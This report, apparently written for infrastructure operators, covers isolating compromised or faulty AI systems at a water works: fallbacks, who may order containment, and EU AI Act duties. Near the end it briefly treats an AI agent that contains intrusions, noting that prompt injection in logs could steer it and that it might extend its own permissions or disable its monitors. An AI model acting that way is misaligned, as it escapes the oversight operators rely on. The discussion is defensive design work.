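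The IEC wants operators to identify their essential functions when they assess risk. A security action may temporarily interrupt a non-essential function, but it should not harm an essential one. If the water works had a list of essential functions, it would probably include the model that closes the chlorine valve but not the demand forecast. The analyst could then cut off the forecast at two in the morning without waking anyone.

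The list needs regular review. An AI pump adviser that was non-essential when the works bought it may have become essential if nobody on the night shift can set the pumps without it. Being listed as essential also shouldn't exempt a compromised system from containment. The sensible reading of IEC's principle is that the operator must have another way to perform the function.

Island mode is the ability to block all traffic across the boundary of a protected network zone. The Civil Infrastructure Platform, an open-source project for industrial Linux, has a compliance table, *iec62443-4-2-FR-5*, that lists island mode among the enhanced requirements for network devices in part 4-2 of IEC 62443. The project's software does not provide island mode, so the application has to. An operator should confirm that a device has it before planning around it.

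In the table, "fail close" means that a boundary device blocks traffic when it breaks. This can cut an AI system off from the process without anyone deciding to isolate it, so a plant that uses such a device needs a fallback even if its security team never plans to isolate anything.

Island mode only stops traffic, so the pumps will keep running only if everything they need is inside the zone. This is partly why CISA, through its CI Fortify initiative, asks operators to rehearse switching to manual operation, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Launches ‘CI Fortify’ to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for Geopolitical Cyber Conflict* reports.

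### Provisions for AI in the joint guidance

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds at which a process returns to non-AI control, for example when the AI system's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. These thresholds are useful only if operators also have the other measures in the guidance, which are a way to return to conventional or manual control and safety procedures that cover the AI system's failure, bypass and replacement.

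For the tank, the procedure could specify that if no valid command arrives for 20 seconds, the local controller takes over the inlet valve and holds the level between 2 and 3 metres. It could then require the supervisor to confirm the level on a gauge that the AI system can't alter, and list the steps for locking the AI system out of the valve. Before cutting the connection, an analyst who has read the procedure will know what the valve will do.

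A threshold on outputs detects different problems from a Simplex margin. An intruder could overfill the tank with commands that each look normal, and only a limit on the level would reveal it. A model that has become less accurate may give absurd commands while the tank is half empty, and a limit on outputs would catch those first. CISA also advises safe operating bounds for OT devices, so an operator who follows the whole guidance would have both kinds of limit. The guidance leaves the figures to each operator, who has to derive them from the physics of the plant and the handover time.

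Some of the protection depends on the purchase contract. CISA advises operators to specify when they can disable a product's AI features, to keep control themselves, and to ask whether the product works without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud. If the AI feature is built into a pump controller with no separate off switch, the only way to contain it may be to shut down the pump.

NIST's planned profile may add detail. Sheh and Stanley list systems it could cover, including AI optimisers that lose performance gradually in bad conditions and alert human supervisors to take further measures. If the alert comes 10 minutes before the optimiser fails, there is time for a 6-minute handover. An intruder would probably suppress the alert, so this helps more with faults than with attacks.

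### Faults that reach the fallback

Sha designed Simplex to cope with faulty software. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original design protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller, and the safety guarantee holds only if the simple controller and the monitor run correctly. If all three run on one server, an intruder who controls the server also controls the simple controller, so switching to it does not protect the plant.

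Shared data cause a similar problem. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a version of Simplex in which both controllers receive all the necessary sensor readings. If an intruder makes the level sensor show 2 metres when the actual level is 4.5, the AI system, the monitor and the fallback all work from the false reading, and the fallback may open the valve further.

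Sha says engineers have to verify, among other things, that the simple controller is protected from the complex part of the system. He and his colleagues also planned to build the simple controller into a chip, where faults in an operating system could not affect it. Nuclear regulators require more separation than this. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* reports that Canadian rules make nuclear plants keep safety systems completely separate from control systems, and that similar rules are common elsewhere. A water works can get some of the same protection cheaply from a float switch wired straight to the inlet pump, which stops the pump at a set water level whatever is happening on the network.

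An AI system may be able to change the controls that staff would use to operate without it. If an agent has permission to reprogram local controllers, staff can't rely on the programs in those controllers once the agent comes under suspicion. The operator should deny the agent that permission from the start and keep a tested copy of each program offline.

Physical damage can defeat a fallback even if it is fully isolated from the intruder. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, points out that a physical failure can change how the plant behaves and make the original Simplex design ineffective, and proposes a version that handles software and physical failures together. For example, if the inlet valve has jammed open, a fallback that works by closing it can't recover the tank, whatever its level, and the operator needs another way to stop the inflow.

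Finally, Simplex requires a process whose state staff can measure and whose behaviour they can predict. A tank meets this requirement, but a radiologist's queue or an agent that opens work orders does not. Checking the output against a few firm rules is a partial substitute, as Sha's sorting example suggests. A simple filter could reject any work order that closes a main valve. But it would not stop an agent from sending a crew to the wrong site all night, and staff would have no way to calculate which of the agent's unfinished jobs a person could safely take over.

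### People as the fallback

Many plants would rely on people to take over from the AI system, at least at first. Staff can cope with situations that no engineer planned for, but they are slow and their skills fade. The joint guidance warns of lost manual skills but doesn't estimate how quickly this happens. If a crew last set the pumps by hand two years ago, the operator doesn't know how long a handover would take and so can't include that time in the tank calculation. CISA regards human oversight as a way of keeping staff in practice, but accepting proposals on a screen does little to prepare them to close a valve.

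The number of staff may be a greater problem than their skill. Suppose a utility uses the same AI product at twelve pumping stations and has three crews on duty at night. Each station is a 20-minute drive from the last and needs 6 minutes of work. If the product goes offline everywhere, each crew has four stations to visit and establishes effective control of the last one after 4 × 26 = 104 minutes. If every tank overflows after 90 minutes without control, the last station on each crew's route overflows, three in all. The manual fallback would have worked well in a test at any single station.

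Long isolation requires even more people. If replacing an agent takes two people at all hours, the utility has to cover 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time jobs at 40 hours each, before holidays and sickness. A utility that cut those jobs when it bought the AI system can't refill them at short notice. CISA advises operators to consider whether an established technology would meet their needs before they choose AI. A fair comparison would count the staff needed to run the plant without the AI system as part of that system's cost.

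Some processes move too fast for people to control or need too many adjustments at once. An automatic fallback can run some of these, and others can stop safely until the AI system returns. If a process can't stop safely and neither people nor a simpler controller can run it, no containment plan will make it safe to isolate the AI system. The operator should build a second, independent means of control before putting an AI system in charge of such a process, or limit the AI system to giving advice.

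## Who decides inside the organisation

A tested fallback lets staff isolate an AI system safely, but someone still has to give the order to isolate it. Colonial Pipeline's supervisor could stop the lines without asking anyone. If the water works has not decided in advance who can give that order, the analyst, the supervisor and the engineer will have to work it out during the incident.

CISA advises operators to set clear roles, partly to avoid confusion over who is responsible for what in a safety or operational incident. The joint guidance names three groups as key stakeholders in AI governance: senior leadership, including the chief executive and the chief information security officer; experts in OT, IT and AI; and cybersecurity teams. The list does not include a separate safety authority. Some OT experts are safety engineers, but an operator could follow the list exactly and still have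 nobody with the authority to forbid removing a protective function.

Saul, the AWS manager who spoke at NIST's May 2026 workshop, says that when customers improvise containment, they do more damage than the attacker. They kill an agent and corrupt the systems that depend on it, or they roll back a model and break other services. His slides give no figures or named cases, and his experience is with cloud customers. Still, his account is a practitioner's testimony that containing AI systems causes harm in practice, which news coverage has so far not shown.

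An operator can assign the decision in five main ways.

### Security decides alone

Under the simplest arrangement, the security authority may cut off any system at any time. This avoids delay, since every phone call gives an intruder more time to spread. At the event MeriTalk covered, Justin Chin of Ping Identity said attackers who obtain access tokens can probe applications faster than human defenders can respond. Security staff also have no output target to meet, so they have less reason than a supervisor to hope an alarm is false.

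But they know much less about the process. Hunter (2019), in *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures*, gives examples from railway interlocking, the equipment that keeps trains off conflicting routes. Updating security software and revoking a certificate or password are routine on an office network. On an interlocking, the update could produce false detections that block the safety function, and the revocation could lock staff out of the system, even in an emergency.

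A good list of essential functions to leave alone would prevent many mistakes by an analyst who decides alone, but operations and safety staff have to help write it, so the analyst is no longer really deciding alone. An outdated list is also dangerous, because the analyst has no reason to phone anyone about a system that isn't on it. Security staff can sensibly act alone on measures that are very unlikely to disturb the process, such as blocking an unrecognised outside address.

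### Operations holds a veto

The supervisor knows things about the plant that aren't in any inventory, for example that an agent is halfway through filling a tank. If the supervisor can refuse any containment measure, nobody will cut off a controller when doing so would cause the most harm. The supervisor is also accountable if the service stops.

The US defence department gives the people responsible for a mission a similar say, but earlier. In its guide to AI cybersecurity, DoD (2025) tells mission and system owners to set security objectives for an AI system as early as possible, because missions vary. It counts availability as one of those objectives, since AI systems can give troops timely information during operations.

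A supervisor who can veto containment may do so too often. While the pumps are running and the attacker is invisible, delay will seem reasonable each time the question comes up. The supervisor may also be judging the state of the plant from screens that display the suspect system's own output.

One remedy is to limit the veto to timing. The supervisor may postpone isolation but has to name an end point, such as when the tank is full, after which the veto lapses. In the earlier cost example, a 20-minute wait adds about $14,000 of expected loss, which is usually less than the cost of a burst pipe.

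A supervisor who wants to refuse containment altogether should need someone else to accept the risk. An advisory DoD guide has a comparable rule for systems that are not yet in use. If a team cannot fix a serious weakness before deployment, an authorising official either withholds authorisation or justifies the deployment in a document that notes the remaining risks. The rule does not cover orders given during an incident, but a plant could apply the same principle, that whoever benefits from keeping the system running should not be the only person who accepts the risk.

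### Safety holds a veto over protective functions

The safety authority could have a firm veto over anything that removes or weakens a protective function, but no say over forecasts or work orders. The analyst and the supervisor could both overlook the loss of such a function. The safety engineer is also under less pressure than they are, because nobody judges the engineer by how quickly an intruder leaves or how much water the works delivers.

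US nuclear law contains the closest precedent, although it gives nobody a veto. 10 CFR 73.58, NRC's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* (2009), requires a reactor operator to assess and manage possible harm to safety and security, including the site emergency plan, before changing the plant's configuration, the facility's condition or its security. The rule covers planned and emergent activities, including system reconfiguration and access restrictions, so it would probably cover revoking an AI system's credentials during an incident. If the operator finds a potential conflict, it must tell the appropriate staff and take compensating measures that maintain both safety and security.

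The rule applies to both safety and security decisions, so a safety engineer who wants to prop open a secure door has to consider the effect on security. The rule lets each operator decide who makes the assessment and who makes the final decision.

The rule may soon become shorter. In June, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed removing section 73.58 and adding a performance-based duty elsewhere in the same regulations. Reactor operators would still have to evaluate and manage changes to safety and security activities to prevent or mitigate harm to either. NRC considers the existing level of detail better suited to guidance. Comments closed on 27 July, and no final rule seems to have appeared by early December. Operators in other sectors who want a model would do better to copy the current text, because it states that the assessment comes before the change and lists the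 kinds of change that count.

For industrial plants in general, the nearest equivalent is IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), better known as TR 63069. It explains how to apply IEC 61508, the main functional safety standard, together with the IEC 62443 security series. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements of its own.

Hunter, who belonged to the working group behind the report but was giving his own views, explains the report's three guiding principles. Security measures should protect safety functions from attack. Safety functions should not open a way around security, as an emergency password might. Security measures should not impair safety functions, and an analyst who shut down the chlorine model would break this last principle.

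Under the first principle, engineers should also evaluate safety functions on the assumption that the security measures work. Critics on the same mailing list objected. The assumption also causes a problem for incident planning, because it has failed by the time anyone considers isolation. Hunter accepts that the wording could be better, but argues that nobody can demonstrate the effectiveness of cybersecurity with the certainty that safety engineers expect of their own equipment, so safety engineers have to rely on security specialists to reduce the risk first.

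Before the report came out, Ladkin (2019) argued in *IEC TR 63069* that safety and security analysis cannot be kept completely separate because their requirements partly contradict each other. For example, an engineer who wants vending machines in an airport terminal to be always available needs the terminal open day and night, while a security engineer wants it open only when guards are on duty. He asked where any standard requires people to compare such demands and resolve the contradictions. The published report has a clause on trade-off analysis and a chapter of no more than two pages on preparing for and handling incidents, but someone at the plant still has to make the trade-off when an incident occurs, even at night.

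A safety veto can fail simply because the engineer is asleep and doesn't hear the phone. An engineer may also veto the removal of a chlorine model that an intruder has disabled because nobody has proved that the plant is safe without it, even though keeping the disabled model protects nothing.

The works can reduce both problems by requiring anyone who refuses an action to propose an alternative. An engineer who won't allow the model to be removed has to say what would make removal acceptable, such as manual sampling, or say that the process should stop. An on-call rota with deputies deals with most missed calls.

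### A joint board decides

A board combines the three kinds of knowledge, and its members can correct one another. For example, the analyst learns that the server hosts a protective function, and the engineer learns that an intruder may have altered it.

Emergency services have long made joint decisions through unified command, part of the Incident Command System common in the United States. When several organisations each have legal responsibility for part of an incident, such as a fire service and a coastguard at a burning ship, their commanders agree on one set of objectives and one plan. Each organisation keeps its own authority, but a single operations chief directs the work.

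A plant's board may not have that division of labour, and it needs all its members. If each of three people independently has a 90 per cent chance of answering the phone at night, the chance of reaching all three is 73 per cent. Boards also tend to compromise, and a compromise can be worse than either side's proposal, as with the agent that loses control of only its outlet valve.

If each board member has a deputy who is just as likely to answer, the chance of filling all three places rises to 97 per cent. Calling people and explaining the problem still takes time, so a board is better suited to decisions that can wait an hour, such as whether to stay isolated through the morning peak. One person should carry out whatever the board decides.

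### Decisions agreed in advance

Under the fifth arrangement, the three authorities settle most of their disagreements before an incident. They agree who may do what to each AI system, and they give people on shift more freedom to act when there is less time to ask.

Saul recommends a containment decision tree for each AI component, setting out what the component does for the business, the ways to contain it, what the business would lose from each, and who has the authority to accept that loss. He advises basing the level of approval on business impact as well as technical severity. Responding to a minor technical fault in a system that runs the pumps would then need more senior approval than responding to a serious fault in a system that drafts reports. Incident responders, machine-learning engineers and business owners should check the tree together. His list, like CISA's, has no safety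 engineer, so a waterworks should add one.

According to Saul, the teams that respond fastest to AI incidents differ from others in how they prepared, not in having more staff or tools. This is one manager's impression, and well-prepared teams may also be better in other ways.

Time is also one of the factors that Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, use to decide how closely people should oversee AI in infrastructure. They describe four modes:

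- AI acts without routine human involvement, for example to balance electrical load within milliseconds, provided that functional safety is assured by the design.
- AI acts while a person watches and can override it, as in predictive maintenance.
- AI waits for a person's approval, as when staff restore or reconfigure a service.
- People set the goals and limits in a crisis, and AI works only within them.

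A plant may use several of these modes at once or switch between them. The paper is a conceptual argument about AI that operates infrastructure, and the researchers did not test the modes in a control room. But the same reasoning applies to containment, because a person who can't act in time adds no protection.

Real incidents will not always match the agreed scenarios. Sharma and Pursiainen stress that some crises go beyond anything assumed beforehand. An analyst who may act alone when there are only seconds to spare also has a reason to exaggerate the urgency of every alarm.

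The operator can remove most of the temptation to claim an emergency by allowing only mild or thoroughly tested measures when there is no time to consult. An analyst who claims an emergency may then block an address or start an automatic fallback, but may not shut down the plant. If an incident matches no scenario, staff take the mild measures and start phoning the people they need to consult.

This arrangement is the best of the five for most plants, mainly because it can use each of the other four where that one works. Security acts alone on harmless measures, operations controls the timing, safety guards the protective functions, and a board meets when the decision can wait for hours.

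### A decision-rights table for the water works

The table illustrates how the works might divide these rights. It does not come from any standard. "Time" means how long a compromised system would probably need to cause serious harm. "Seconds" is too short for a phone call, "minutes" is long enough for people on shift to act and make a few calls, and "hours" is long enough to wake people and hold a meeting. All three authorities approve the table beforehand, so "nobody" means nobody has to agree at the time.

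| Role of the AI system | Time | Who may act | Who must agree | Whom to tell | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Seconds | An automatic rule blocks outside traffic | Nobody | Analyst and supervisor | The block stays |
| Advice | Minutes | Analyst isolates the system | Nobody | Supervisor, before the cut | Analyst goes ahead |
| Advice | Hours | Security authority orders isolation | Supervisor, on timing | Safety authority | Isolation goes ahead |
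| Direct control | Seconds | A monitor switches to the automatic fallback | Nobody | Supervisor, then analyst | The fallback keeps control |
| Direct control | Minutes | Supervisor starts the fallback, then analyst cuts the connection | Supervisor | On-call safety engineer | Analyst blocks outside traffic and sends someone to the control room |
| Direct control | Hours | Supervisor arranges the handover, then security authority orders the cut | Supervisor and safety authority | Duty executive | The supervisor hands over at the next quiet period, and the cut follows |
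| Protective function | Seconds | Separate, hard-wired protection stops the process | Nobody | Supervisor and safety engineer | The process stays stopped |
| Protective function | Minutes | Supervisor adds other protection or stops the process, then analyst removes the function | On-call safety engineer; supervisor, on timing | Security authority | The function stays, without outside traffic, and the supervisor adds protection or stops the process |
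| Protective function | Hours | Safety authority arranges a replacement, then security authority orders the removal | All three authorities | Duty executive | As for minutes |
| Cyber defence | Seconds | A separate gateway suspends the system's power to disconnect equipment | Nobody | Analyst and supervisor | The suspension stays |
| Cyber defence | Minutes | Analyst makes the system read-only and monitors the network by other means | Nobody | Supervisor | Analyst goes ahead |
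| Cyber defence | Hours | Security authority replaces the system | Supervisor, on timing | Safety authority | The system stays read-only |

If a call goes unanswered, the pump adviser is isolated, because the works loses little without its advice. A protective function, however, stays in place in the same situation, because removing protection should require explicit consent. But a compromised protective function can't be trusted, so the supervisor has to add other protection or stop the process.

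The works also needs rules for using the table. When one server hosts systems with different roles, the stricter row governs any measure that affects the whole server. When nobody can tell how much time there is, staff use the "minutes" rows. Each person has five minutes to answer before the caller tries the deputy, who also has five minutes. If neither answers, the default applies. Disputes about service go to a duty executive, who can accept a loss of output but can't waive a condition the safety authority has set.

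Some rows won't suit other operators. A plant with no automatic fallback can't use the "seconds" row for direct control, and a hospital that can't safely stop operating needs different defaults for its protective functions.

### One alarm at two in the morning

Suppose the alarm comes at 2:00. The inventory shows that the server hosts both the pump adviser and the model that closes a valve when the chlorine dose drifts. Shutting down the server would stop both, so the row for protective functions applies to a shutdown. Water takes 50 minutes to travel from the dosing point to the first customer, so staff have less than an hour to decide.

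At 2:03 the analyst blocks the server's outside traffic, which the analyst can do without anyone's agreement, and phones the supervisor. Data stop leaving the server. At 2:10 the analyst finds that an unknown account has opened the chlorine model's files, and asks for permission to isolate the server completely.

The supervisor refuses because a handheld test has just shown a normal dose, and without the model nobody would notice if the dose drifted. The analyst replies that the intruder may already have disabled the model, in which case removing it would not reduce the works' protection. Neither of them can settle this, because the safety engineer must agree to the model's removal.

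The analyst phones the engineer at 2:12, gets no answer, and tries the deputy at 2:17. The deputy picks up at 2:19 and suggests testing the water by hand every 20 minutes. At worst, the dose goes wrong just after a test, and the next test comes 20 minutes later. Getting the result and closing the outlet takes another 10 minutes, so the bad water has travelled for 30 of its 50 minutes. Hand testing is fast enough to replace the model, and an intruder on the server can't interfere with it. The deputy agrees to the isolation once the testing has started.

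The supervisor still objects because the only other operator on shift would have to leave the pumps to do the testing, and the works might miss its delivery target. The dispute is now about service, so it goes to the duty executive. At 2:30 the executive accepts fixed pump settings and lower output for the night, and calls in a third operator for 5:00, before demand rises. The first hand test, at 2:35, gives a normal result. At 2:40 the analyst disconnects the server from the network but leaves it switched on to preserve the evidence in its memory.

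Blocking the data took 3 minutes and full isolation took 40. The delay was acceptable, but the margin was small. If the dose had gone wrong just after the 2:10 test, the 2:35 test would have revealed it, and the crew could have closed the outlet by 2:45, 15 minutes before the water reached anyone. The supervisor should still have started regular testing at 2:10, when the analyst first doubted the model, because adding protection requires no permission.

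If neither engineer had answered, the default would have applied from 2:22. The server would have stayed on the plant network with no outside traffic, and the supervisor would have had to start testing or stop the supply. If any test had shown a dangerous dose, the supervisor could have closed the outlet at once, and the town would have used the water already in the tanks.

### When an AI system does the containing

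The analyst in this example could be an AI agent that detects an intruder and cuts connections itself. It would be running at two in the morning and could act within a second, but it could also cut off the chlorine model just as quickly.

Such an agent should act without approval only when the measure can't affect the process, or when a tested automatic fallback takes over. Blocking an unlisted outside address usually qualifies, but removing a protective function or shutting down a shared server does not. Acting at many sites at once doesn't qualify either, because a false alarm could then shut down all twelve of a utility's pumping stations. The agent also shouldn't be able to extend its own permissions or disable whatever monitors it.

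Something outside the agent has to enforce these limits, because the logs the agent reads could contain a prompt injection. If a separate gateway accepts only the listed measures, an attacker can at most make the agent block a few addresses.

Sharma and Pursiainen would require human approval before AI restores or reconfigures a service. By the same reasoning, an agent might disconnect a system without approval but should get approval before reconnecting it.

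Letting a person override the agent is useful only if they can do it in time. In the earlier tank example, which allows 4 minutes, an analyst who needed 6 minutes to check and restore the connection would be too late.

MeriTalk reports that at the December event, Chin suggested introducing access gateways in monitoring-only mode and tightening their rules gradually. An operator could introduce a containing agent the same way. For the first few months, the agent would only record what it would have cut, and staff would check each entry against the state of the plant at the time. This would show how often the agent would have interrupted a healthy process, but probably not how it would behave in a real attack, because few plants would be attacked during the trial.

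The agent can't answer for a bad decision, so a person has to, and an investigator needs to know which person. Saul recommends a named owner for every non-human identity, someone who understands both the technology and the business. At the water works, the security authority could own the containing agent and answer for what it does within its limits, as it would for a human analyst's actions. The safety authority would answer for approving any measure that affects protection, and the operational authority would answer for keeping the fallback ready. CISA advises giving an AI system its own identity in the logs, distinct from ordinary users and machines, which would let investigators see whether the agent or the analyst cut the connection.

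Power grids already have protective relays that disconnect faulty lines faster than anyone could react, and the engineers who choose the settings answer for them. In the same way, an AI agent's owner can fairly be held responsible for a half-second decision it made while they were asleep, but only if the agent's powers are as firmly fixed as a relay's settings. If the agent can choose from an open-ended set of actions, its owner can't know what they are accepting responsibility for.

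### Slow decisions and blurred responsibility

The main objection to sharing these decisions is that consultation is slow and lets everyone blame someone else. Both problems are real. In the earlier cost example, approvals that took 12 hours made isolation more expensive than doing nothing.

But much of containment needs no consultation. At the water works, the analyst stopped the data within 3 minutes without consulting anyone. The calls that followed took 37 minutes, which seems reasonable because they concerned a step that could have left a town without protection against overdosed water.

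Forty minutes is far too long to wait during the very fast attack in the earlier example, which causes a serious loss within 15 minutes on average. An analyst acting alone who needs only 10 minutes to read the alarm and act would still be too late about half the time. Only automatic measures are likely to work in time, and agreeing on those beforehand requires a joint decision.

When a board votes and records only the result, it becomes unclear who is responsible for what. A record avoids this if it lists who gave the order, what each of the others agreed to, and who accepted the resulting losses. In the example, the analyst answers for isolating the server, the deputy for judging that a test every 20 minutes was enough, and the executive for the lost output. If a customer fell ill because the tests were too far apart, investigators would know to examine the deputy's judgement. If the analyst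 had decided alone, they would have had to answer for a chlorine risk they were not trained to assess.

Recording names can also make people defensive, and refusing often feels safer than agreeing. The works should therefore record refusals in the same way, so that an engineer who blocks an isolation has to answer for what the intruder does next. The record should include the engineer's name, the reason, the proposed alternative and the time the refusal expires.

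At a small operator such as a rural water works, one person may run the pumps, look after the safety equipment and receive the security alarms at night. That person can't usefully veto their own decisions. Neighbouring utilities could share an on-call safety engineer, but the engineer would need to know each plant well enough to answer quickly. Otherwise the small works has to rely more on defaults agreed in advance, and probably shouldn't give an AI system control of anything that one person can't take over by hand.

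## Regulators, governments and AI suppliers

The water works may not fully control its own AI systems, although the decision-rights table is written as if it does. A regulator may require the works to stop using a system, a government may order a supplier to withdraw the underlying model, and only the supplier may be able to restore that model. None of these outsiders can see the level in the tank. If one of them acts first, the three authorities at the works can decide only how to manage without the AI system.

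### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

Several duties in the European Union's AI Act affect containment directly. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use it. The water works would normally be a deployer. Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems. In infrastructure, these are AI systems intended as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, according to the European Commission's page of examples, *Critical Infrastructure*.

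*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used solely for optimisation, efficiency, convenience or similar non-safety purposes does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The provider determines the intended purpose, so a supplier can influence a product's legal status by selling it as an optimiser, although the failure test limits that influence.

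The table applies these tests to AI systems at the water works. It is an interpretation, not an official classification.

| AI system | Purpose, and effect of a failure | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Model that closes a valve when the chlorine dose drifts | Prevents harm to customers | Safety component |
| Pump adviser whose proposals the supervisor checks | Saves energy; a bad proposal can be refused | Not a safety component |
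| AI controller that sets the pump speeds | Saves energy, but a failure could burst a main | Uncertain |
| AI agent that cuts connections during an intrusion | Protects the network, but a false alarm could remove a protective function | Uncertain |

The pump controller is hard to classify. Under recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, safety components protect infrastructure directly but "are not necessary in order for the system to function", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The pumps need a controller to function, which suggests that it is not a safety component. But the Commission counts AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, even though traffic lights also need a controller.

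Some of the Commission's examples are also difficult to tell apart. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown, but not if it only flags anomalies for a human operator to check. AI that forecasts grid imbalances is not high-risk, even though the Commission says a malfunction could affect grid stability. These examples come from draft guidelines. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) reports that the consultation on them closed on 23 June, about two weeks before legislators adopted the new definition. An operator would be wise to treat a direct controller as high-risk if its failure could hurt someone.

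The draft guidelines add that an infrastructure AI system is high-risk only if its deployer is a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive on resilience. The same chlorine model could be high-risk at a city's water works but not at a small rural one, although water with too much chlorine is just as harmful in both places. Critical entities do not have to tell AI suppliers about their designation and can instead require compliance with the high-risk rules in their procurement documents.

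None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which may include the model that sorts a radiologist's queue. The reasons were delays in writing technical standards and setting up national supervision.

Systems already in use on the starting date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. A privately owned works that installs a chlorine model in November 2027 might therefore never have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. An operator that replaces the underlying model with a very different one after an incident might bring an old system under the Act, so it should ask its lawyers before the rebuild.

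### Security tools that can affect safety

Under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. This exclusion makes sense for a tool that only monitors, such as the Commission's example of an AI system that monitors traffic on a grid's communication networks and alerts security staff to possible intrusions. The system works independently of the OT that controls the grid, so a false alarm does not affect the electricity supply until a person responds.

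An AI agent that cuts connections itself is different, because it could disconnect the chlorine model by mistake. But its purpose is still cybersecurity, so a provider could argue that the exclusion applies. McCann FitzGerald notes that the Commission clearly separates "safety components" from "cybersecurity components".

The opposing argument is that the amended articles classify a system by what its failure would do and make no exception for security tools. A recital helps lawyers interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles. This reading also fits the Act's aim of protecting health and safety better, because overdosed water harms customers in the same way whatever the purpose of the tool that removed the protection. Courts have not had a chance to settle the question because the duties do not yet apply.

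If the exclusion covers such agents, their providers won't have to build in the human oversight that the Act requires of high-risk systems, though an operator can still demand it by contract.

### Stopping in a safe state

Under the Act's rule on human oversight, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can override their outputs and stop them. A "stop" button or similar procedure should halt the system in a safe state.

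The article refers to the safe state of the AI system, which may not be a safe state of the process it controls. Suppose an AI controller at a waterworks responds to the stop button by saving its log and closing its connections. It has halted cleanly, but a tank's inlet valve is still open. The water reaches the overflow four minutes later, and the pump hall floods. The provider may still have met the requirement as written.

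A provider often can't ensure on its own that stopping an AI system is safe, because it doesn't know how big the plant's tanks are or who is on shift. Article 14 of the EU AI Act lets providers build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer. Before buying a system, the deployer should ask what happens to each valve and pump when someone presses stop, and then install a fallback that deals with it.

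The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A supervisor who must call a manager before stopping the AI system arguably lacks that authority, but one who can stop it without consulting anyone could remove a protective function by mistake. The article leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, so they can require the safety engineer's agreement to stop protective functions, as in the decision-rights table.

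### The duty to suspend use

Article 26 also comes close to imposing a legal duty to isolate. Deployers must suspend use of a system if they have reason to think that using it according to its instructions may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. They must also inform, without undue delay, the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale.

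The duty applies more clearly to a faulty model than to one an intruder has taken over. A chlorine model that misses dangerous doses in cold weather creates a risk even when staff follow the instructions, whereas in an attack the risk comes from the intruder.

The article makes no exception for a system whose suspension would endanger people. If the chlorine model misses half of all drifts, it is unsafe, but suspending it without a replacement means missing all of them. A sensible operator would arrange hand testing first and then suspend the model. In the earlier example, this took less than half an hour. The article requires a prompt report but sets no deadline in minutes for the suspension, so this sequence is probably defensible. The operator should record why it waited, since an investigator could read the duty more strictly.

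The works can also suspend use of the AI system without shutting down the server, as long as the fallback has control and the AI system can't send commands.

### Reporting and evidence

Under *Article 73*, providers must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority as soon as they establish a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the AI system and the incident. They must report no later than 15 days after they or the deployer become aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died, or two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Providers may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

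The two-day reporting limit may apply less often than it appears to. Latham & Watkins notes that the disruption has to be "serious and irreversible". A town losing its water for one night is serious but arguably not irreversible. Under the AI Act, providers of infrastructure AI that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

Providers also must not alter the AI system during an investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless they tell the authorities first. This could prevent a provider from retraining the model the next morning to see whether the fault disappears, but the works can still disconnect a server. If the works can't reach the provider, the reporting rules apply to the works instead, adapted as necessary. Its staff could then face the same restriction, so their containment plan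 should require them to copy the evidence before any rollback.

*Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the duty to report serious incidents. The Omnibus postponed the classification and design rules but left this date unchanged. Because the reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, it probably has little effect on infrastructure before December 2027.

The authority has seven days after a report to take appropriate measures, which under EU product law can include withdrawing a product from the market. For AI systems under its direct supervision, the EU's AI Office can order corrective action and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily income or turnover until it complies. An operator could therefore lose an AI system that works well at its site because the same product failed elsewhere. Seven days is enough time to prepare a fallback only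 if someone tells the operator at the start of that period.

### Rules for particular sectors

In some sectors the EU's AI Act works mainly through older laws. The European Commission must take the Act's design requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. For machinery, it must add matching health and safety requirements that apply by 2 August 2028.

The machinery requirements have to reflect the AI Act's rules on design, quality management and incident reporting, but not Article 26, which contains the duty to suspend. An AI safety function built into a crane would then need a way to stop safely, but the AI Act might not require the crane's operator to use that stop, though workplace safety law may well do so.

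These rules bring security and safety together only at the design stage, where a high-risk product has to meet requirements for both, but engineers can still assess the two separately. A product that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, automatically satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. None of these rules requires a security analyst to consult a safety engineer before cutting a connection. The US nuclear rule 10 CFR 73.58 comes closer because it requires operators to assess how a change would affect both safety and security before they make it.

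Grid operators also receive operating instructions, US pipeline companies must follow security directives, and EU aviation has information-security rules. Operators in these sectors should check who may give them an order, whether they may refuse one that would endanger people, and whether their safety authority has to take part. If a rule doesn't address the safety authority's involvement, operators can require it in their own procedures.

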